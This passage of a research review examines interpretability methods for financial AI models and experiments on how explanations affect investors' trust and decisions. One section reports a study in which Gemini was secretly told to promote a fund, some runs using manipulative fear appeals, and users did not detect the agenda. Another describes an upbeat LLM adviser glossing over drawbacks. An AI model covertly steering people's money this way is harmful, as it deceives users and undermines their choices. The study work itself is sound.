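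Deleting the active features in the last layer raised the network's squared error by 0.122, from a normal level of about 0.002. The features therefore influenced the forecasts, even though the forecasts had no predictive value, with an R² of about −0.8%. This kind of intervention can identify what drives an output, but it doesn't test whether the output is accurate.

A few features did track financial stress. One had a correlation of 0.79 with an official stress index that was not among the inputs. Roy and colleagues think these features may simply reflect the volatility of the inputs, which tends to rise when stress does.

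The brain-scan study does not report an untrained control for its labels. But in its steering tests, strengthening a topic's features produced words about that topic, so the labels are unlikely to be artifacts.

### Checking a rationale from the inside

Suppose a fund runs an open model that recommends buying Tarnbrook Pumps, with a written rationale that orders rose and debt fell. A researcher could weaken the model's internal features for debt and run it again. If the probability of "buy" dropped from 0.80 to 0.45, that would be evidence that those features influenced the recommendation. The written rationale cannot provide this evidence. A changed-fact test would require the researcher to invent a believable set of filings with higher debt, but this method does not.

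The result would still depend on how accurate the label is, because a feature labeled "debt" might respond to any bad financial news. Chen and colleagues' feature for risk aversion has the public label "avoidance and caution in various contexts", which covers much more than investing. Very strong steering can also push the activations into states that no real text would produce, and at extreme strengths Gemma stopped writing coherently.

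A scan can also miss the real reason entirely. Chen and colleagues assigned only 6% of the internal features to their 46 topics, and their percentages are shares of those features' contributions alone. None of the topics is a share's quoted price. If the model bought any share quoted below ten dollars, the scan might show a sensible mixture of leverage and revenue growth, adding up to 100%, with no sign of the broken price feed.

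Most importantly, these methods require the model's weights, which users of commercial models such as GPT-5.5 do not have. Chen and colleagues repeated their risk-aversion instructions on GPT-5.5 and again found sudden jumps, but they steered only Gemma. A fund could give an open model the same filings and scan that model instead, but this would explain only the open model's decision.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

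Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons, a network's basic calculating units, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

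In an essay, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

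Other work gives the idea some support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, provides descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

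If Cammarata is right, a fund with an open model would not need to train an autoencoder or worry about what the autoencoder leaves out. It could examine the parts that the model computes with and attach a description to nearly all of them. The descriptions would still be interpretations, and there would be a great many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, so a readable account of one "buy" recommendation would still have to summarize heavily. Readable neurons also would not help a fund whose supplier keeps the weights private.

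## How explanations change what investors do

Most investors read the chart or note that comes with a forecast and decide whether to follow it, without examining the model's neurons or rerunning it with altered filings. The explanation may affect how much they trust the model, how often they accept its advice, how well they understand it and how good their decisions are. Most experiments measure only some of these outcomes, and readers can easily assume that the unmeasured ones changed in the same direction.

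### Trust, acceptance, understanding and good decisions

Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale, and acceptance by counting how often people follow the advice. They can test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do, though many researchers only ask whether people feel they understand it. To measure how good people's decisions are, researchers need to know which decisions were right.

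The portfolio manager would learn from an honest note on Tarnbrook Pumps that the model recommends buying any share quoted below ten dollars. The manager would then understand the model better, trust it less, reject the "buy" and make a better decision. After reading the polished note about orders and debt, the manager could instead understand the model less, trust it more, accept the "buy" and make a worse decision.

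Suppose a model makes 100 calls on whether a share will go up or down, and 55 are right. Rejecting a call means betting on the other direction, so rejecting a wrong call is a correct decision. If a reader follows a share a of the right calls and a share b of the wrong ones, then

correct decisions = 55a + 45(1 − b)

| Reader | Right calls followed | Wrong calls followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
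|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70% blindly | 38.5 | 31.5 | 70 | 52 |
| Follows 90% blindly | 49.5 | 40.5 | 90 | 54 |
| Follows 80% of right calls and 40% of wrong ones | 44 | 18 | 62 | 71 |

Going from 70% to 90% means following 20 more calls, 11 right and 9 wrong, for a net gain of only two correct decisions. The reader in the bottom row does best by far but follows the fewest calls, so a study that measured only acceptance would rank this reader last. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

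Nobody could sort monthly return forecasts this well, because that would require predicting returns far better than the best models do. But an investor might well catch the forecasts based on an outdated price or another company's accounts.

The formula also matters for interpreting experiments. Researchers often show participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. If an explanation then makes participants follow both kinds more often by the same amount, the number of correct decisions does not change.

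### One sentence in a lemonade game

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested whether a short explanation makes people more willing to take advice and pay for it. The 449 participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand rather than making investments. On each of 14 game days, they used the weather forecast and the price of lemons to choose how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number after they had chosen, and they could switch to it.

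Everyone got the same quality of advice, and only the wording differed. One group read only the algorithm's recommendation, such as six cups. A second group also read that the recommendation drew on several years of data from lemonade stands. A third read that it drew on their own past sales and market demand as well. A fourth read about the stand data and that the algorithm was 90% certain. A fifth read that the advice came from a "human expert". This made no significant difference to initial acceptance, so there was no sign of algorithm aversion at the start.

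On the first day of advice, 73% of the group that read about the 90% certainty accepted it, compared with an average of 57% for the other wordings. The advice was then perfect for several days, and by day 7 average acceptance had risen to 85.5%. That day, the adviser told everyone to make ten cups, and nobody bought any. The next day, acceptance fell by 41% in the group with no explanation, 16% in the group that read about sales and demand, and 21% in the group that read about certainty.

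At the end, participants said how much they would pay to keep the advice. Those who had received an explanation offered an average of 1.8 game coins, compared with 1.0 for those who hadn't. Each coin was worth two US cents, so the difference was about 1.6 cents.

Sticking with the adviser after one mistake was sensible, because its advice was right about nine times in ten. The statement about certainty was true and useful. But the sentence about sales and demand would have read the same if the adviser had been guessing, so it gave no information about accuracy. None of the sentences could have warned participants about the mistake on day 7.

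Convenience had a larger effect than any explanation. When participants could let the adviser decide for them without first making their own choice, acceptance rose from 66% to 94%.

### Charts and rules beside a stock forecast

In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues ran an experiment on stock trading. They recruited about 250 people and analyzed the answers of the 184 who passed attention checks, all of whom had little or no trading experience. Each person made four decisions about buying or selling real stocks and earned £0.50 for every correct one. Participants saw a price chart with technical indicators, a model's forecast of whether the price would be higher in a week, and the model's confidence in that forecast.

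Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each of three kinds of explanation. The first kind listed three similar past days and the model's predictions for them. The second colored each indicator by its SHAP value. The third gave a short rule, such as one indicator being above a threshold, and showed how much less precise the rule became without each condition.

The model got about 71% of directions right on its test data, partly because the researchers had picked the four of about 500 stocks that it predicted best. In the experiment, however, they showed equal numbers of right and wrong forecasts, so anyone who followed every forecast would have been right half the time.

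When the model was confident, participants made the correct decision 52.5% of the time with SHAP colors, 50.5% with rules and 43.0% with similar days. When it was not confident, they were correct most often with no explanation, 52.4% of the time. Cau and colleagues conclude that designers should show SHAP values or rules when the model is confident and no explanation when it isn't.

Their regression results also make it possible to calculate how often participants followed right and wrong forecasts.

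| Explanation | Confident: right followed | Confident: wrong followed | Unconfident: right followed | Unconfident: wrong followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Similar days | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| SHAP colors | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Rules | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only about 46 decisions, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points. With rules and a confident model, participants followed right and wrong forecasts equally often. Rules look helpful there mainly because participants with no explanation followed far more wrong forecasts than right ones. Nothing obvious on the screen explains this, so the particular price charts may have been misleading.

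With the two confidence levels weighted equally, participants were right about 46% of the time, whichever kind of explanation they saw and even when they saw none. Explanations improved accuracy on confident forecasts but reduced it by about as much on unconfident ones. Showing explanations only with confident forecasts, as the paper recommends, would have produced an accuracy of about 52%. That is still close to chance, and it is calculated from the same data that led to the recommendation.

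The confidence figures may have misled people too. Forecasts in the confident group came with stated confidence of 75% to 90%, but half of them were wrong by design, so participants who sensibly relied on that number would have gained nothing. When asked what had helped them decide, participants ranked the explanation below both the price chart and the forecast.

### Real clients and their own savings

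*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which investors had much more at stake. The trial ran on the website of a leading French robo-adviser and covered 4,645 savings contracts signed over 105 days. Clients filled in a questionnaire about their finances and goals, and the program gave them a risk score from 2 to 10. The portfolio for a score of 2 had 70% of the money in funds that protect the capital, while the portfolio for a score of 10 was entirely in shares. Clients could accept the portfolio for their score or choose another.

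About half of the contracts came with a bar chart of the factors behind the score, such as how long the client planned to invest and their attitude to risk. The program adds up the client's answers by fixed rules, so the researchers did not need an approximation such as SHAP. The chart was faithful to those rules, but it showed the typical client with a given score, so every chart for a score of 9 had the same bars, whatever the client's own answers were.

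Clients accepted the recommended portfolio in 55.26% of contracts with the chart and 54.63% without it. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with any effect on acceptance from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. The chart also had no reliable effect on how far clients moved from the recommended score or how often they explored other portfolios. In one analysis, clients on computers who chose a safer portfolio went further below the recommended score if they had seen the chart, but this result disappeared once the researchers accounted for clients' previous use of the platform.

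Clients on phones had about 37% higher odds of accepting than clients on computers, and first-time users about 39% higher odds than returning ones. The researchers did not assign people to phones or computers, so these differences may reflect the kind of people who use each.

The trial is strong evidence that this chart did not make clients much more willing to accept the advice. It provides little evidence about whether the chart improved their decisions, because nobody knows which clients should have accepted. A client with a score of 9 who needs the money next year might see from the chart that typical clients with that score invest for much longer, and sensibly choose something safer. If the chart also reassured clients whose score suited them, the two effects could leave the overall acceptance rate unchanged.

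An explanation might raise acceptance in a laboratory but not on a real platform for several reasons. Many clients probably knew what they wanted before they saw the recommendation. For example, among those without the chart who rejected a score of 8, 74% moved to the all-share portfolio. Players of the lemonade game had no such plans and only a few dollars at stake. They also received advice day after day and quickly saw whether it was good, whereas a saver makes one choice and may wait years to learn how it turned out.

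The explanations differed as well. Ben David and colleagues put theirs in the same sentence as the advice, where players could hardly miss it, while French clients could sign a contract without studying the chart. The French data also include only people who signed, so the acceptance rate would not show whether the chart had persuaded some visitors to sign or put others off. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which suggests that the chart did neither on a large scale.

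### The adviser people liked better

Unlike a chart, a language model can answer questions and change its tone. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations with advisers built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. Each of the 60 participants included in the analysis played an invented investor, such as a cautious saver who wanted regular dividends. The adviser first asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks one at a time. Participants ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them, and the researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's ranking of how well each stock suited the investor.

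The study varied the adviser but not whether it gave reasons. About half the participants compared an outgoing, agreeable adviser with a careful, anxious one. Their rankings had an average correlation with the expert's of 0.12 after they talked to the outgoing adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the careful one. Yet they were more willing to use the outgoing adviser again, rating their willingness at 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 4.9 for the careful one.

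The outgoing adviser used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the careful one used more negative and uncertain language. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser's personality can lead investors to trust worse advice. The preference for the outgoing adviser is fairly clear, but the evidence that its advice was worse is weak. With only four stocks to rank, correlations vary a lot by chance, and a difference of 0.14 between groups of about 30 rankings is within one standard error of zero. A safer conclusion is that people preferred the outgoing adviser even though its advice was no better.

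The other participants compared an adviser that used the preferences it had collected with one that did not. The average correlation was 0.31 with these preferences and 0.11 without them. It was 0.48 when the adviser had identified the investor's preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had identified them incorrectly. In the latter case, participants tended to favor the stocks that suited the investor least.

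Some of that gap may come from the participants. A few confused growth stocks with value stocks (shares that look cheap). They would probably have given the adviser wrong answers and ranked the stocks badly whatever it said. But participants rated the two advisers about the same on trust and on whether the adviser understood their needs. The ratings differed significantly only on how well the adviser provided financial knowledge. Satisfaction and trust were therefore poor guides to whether the advice suited the investor.

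### Turning up the persuasion

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation and kept the task the same. Half of the 320 participants judged whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half judged whether a student would pass a course, so none made investment decisions. Each participant saw 20 cases with a prediction from GPT-4o and learned after each case whether they had been right.

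Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a paragraph of reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote these reasons after giving its verdict.

Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. The effect was less certain with reasons written to be persuasive, and it weakened with those written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

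Accuracy did not rise, although GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases and following it more often should have helped. Following ten more predictions in every 100, seven right and three wrong, would have meant a net gain of four correct decisions. An unplanned analysis suggests that accuracy did not rise because much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions, so people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This evidence is tentative because the increase in agreement was modest and the study could easily have missed a gain of one or two percentage points in accuracy.

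Among participants given only predictions, 30% did better than GPT-4o on the cases they saw. The share was 31% with neutral reasons, 23% with persuasive reasons and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Extremely persuasive reasons made people take longer to decide after reading them, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

### When the model has a fund to sell

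The largest experiment on investment text tested a model whose responses were not meant to be neutral. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, health and finance. In the finance task, 3,309 people in Britain, the United States and India divided imaginary money between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky.

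About a third of the participants then read cards with arguments for one fund and against the other. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers had secretly told Gemini to promote one of the funds. In one version, they also told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts. In the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Everyone then divided the money again and could stake a small real bonus on the result.

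| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already favored the promoted fund or neither, and moved strongly toward it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Favored the other fund, and switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked bonus money on their choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to consult a professional adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

Talking to Gemini changed people's choices far more than the cards did, and it also made them more willing to risk their bonus. The manipulative version was significantly more effective than the version told not to deceive only at strengthening a preference people already had. The version told not to deceive still changed most people's minds, using ordinary arguments for a fund.

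The task had no correct answer, so the study could not measure whether people chose well. Agreeing with Gemini was not a sign of a better decision, because the researchers had chosen the fund. The study also does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the cards gave reasons too. Gemini's advantage may have come from the back-and-forth, the amount of text or its ability to answer each person's doubts.

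Participants did not seem to notice that Gemini had an agenda. In both versions, they gave an average rating of about 3.8 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision. Investors could face the same problem if a bank instructed its chatbot to favor the bank's own funds. The chatbot's stated reasons might all be true, but a faithful explanation would have to mention the instruction.

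The results varied by subject. Gemini was least effective in health, where the version told not to deceive was worse than cards at strengthening a preference. Experiments on other subjects therefore may not predict how people will respond to investment advice.

### Putting a chart into words

A language model can also describe an attribution of another model's forecast, as in the note about Tarnbrook's momentum and value. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kinds used to explain models, including SHAP and LIME charts. Each person saw every chart both with and without a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one chart was financial, and it ranked the features that mattered most to a credit-risk model. The others covered subjects such as bicycle rentals, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards.

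Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale with the descriptions, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and the gains were largest among people with the least experience of such charts.

These ratings measure how participants felt, and the main results do not show whether they understood the model correctly or could tell a good prediction from a bad one. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check.

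Truss and colleagues calculate that nearly all of the increase in trust came through better perceived understanding. But participants rated trust and understanding for the same chart, so someone who liked the description may have given higher ratings for both. The descriptions may also have raised trust directly. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards included the finding that such heatmaps had made inspectors more accurate, which gives readers a reason to trust the tool even if they still cannot follow the heatmap.

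Some evidence suggests that written explanations can improve actual understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read a written account of SHAP values understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values, but were no more likely to agree with the model. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the goal is for investors to understand the model or to accept its advice.

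### Designs that help people catch errors

An explanation can help readers catch errors only if it differs in a way they can notice when the forecast is wrong. A list of inputs or a cheerful tone is usually the same whether the forecast is right or wrong, and a language model can argue equally fluently for a right or a wrong answer. Such explanations can raise trust or agreement, but they give readers little help in deciding when to disagree.

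The circuit-board heatmap is a counterexample from outside finance. It marks the part of the board that led the model to flag a fault, so an inspector can look there and check without having to trust the model. In the study that Truss and colleagues took it from, heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and faulty boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%.

The closest equivalent for Tarnbrook would be a note that links each figure to its source and gives the date of the share price. A portfolio manager who saw "$9" next to a current market price of $90 could spot the error without understanding the network. But the note has to include the price, and the polished note does not.

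A reliable confidence figure can also help readers decide when to overrule a model. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. This would probably help lenders more than stock pickers, because a loan-default model can distinguish a 2% risk from a 40% one, while a well-calibrated model of monthly stock returns would put nearly every prediction close to 50%.

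Marusich and colleagues also describe an experiment on logic questions in which a permanent warning about relying on a language model tended to help people rely on the model more appropriately. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. Neither result comes from finance, and an investor who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it.

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, so the results may not apply to professionals. Analysts know more about what to check, but they may also have firmer opinions and less time. A fund can test this with its own staff by planting errors in some notes, such as an old price or another company's revenue. It can then compare how often analysts catch the errors, and how often they wrongly reject sound notes, with and without the explanation.

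The fund would know which notes contained planted errors, so it could count how many were caught without waiting for returns. With 100 faulty notes in each version, an increase from 40% caught to 60% would be nearly three standard errors above no difference.
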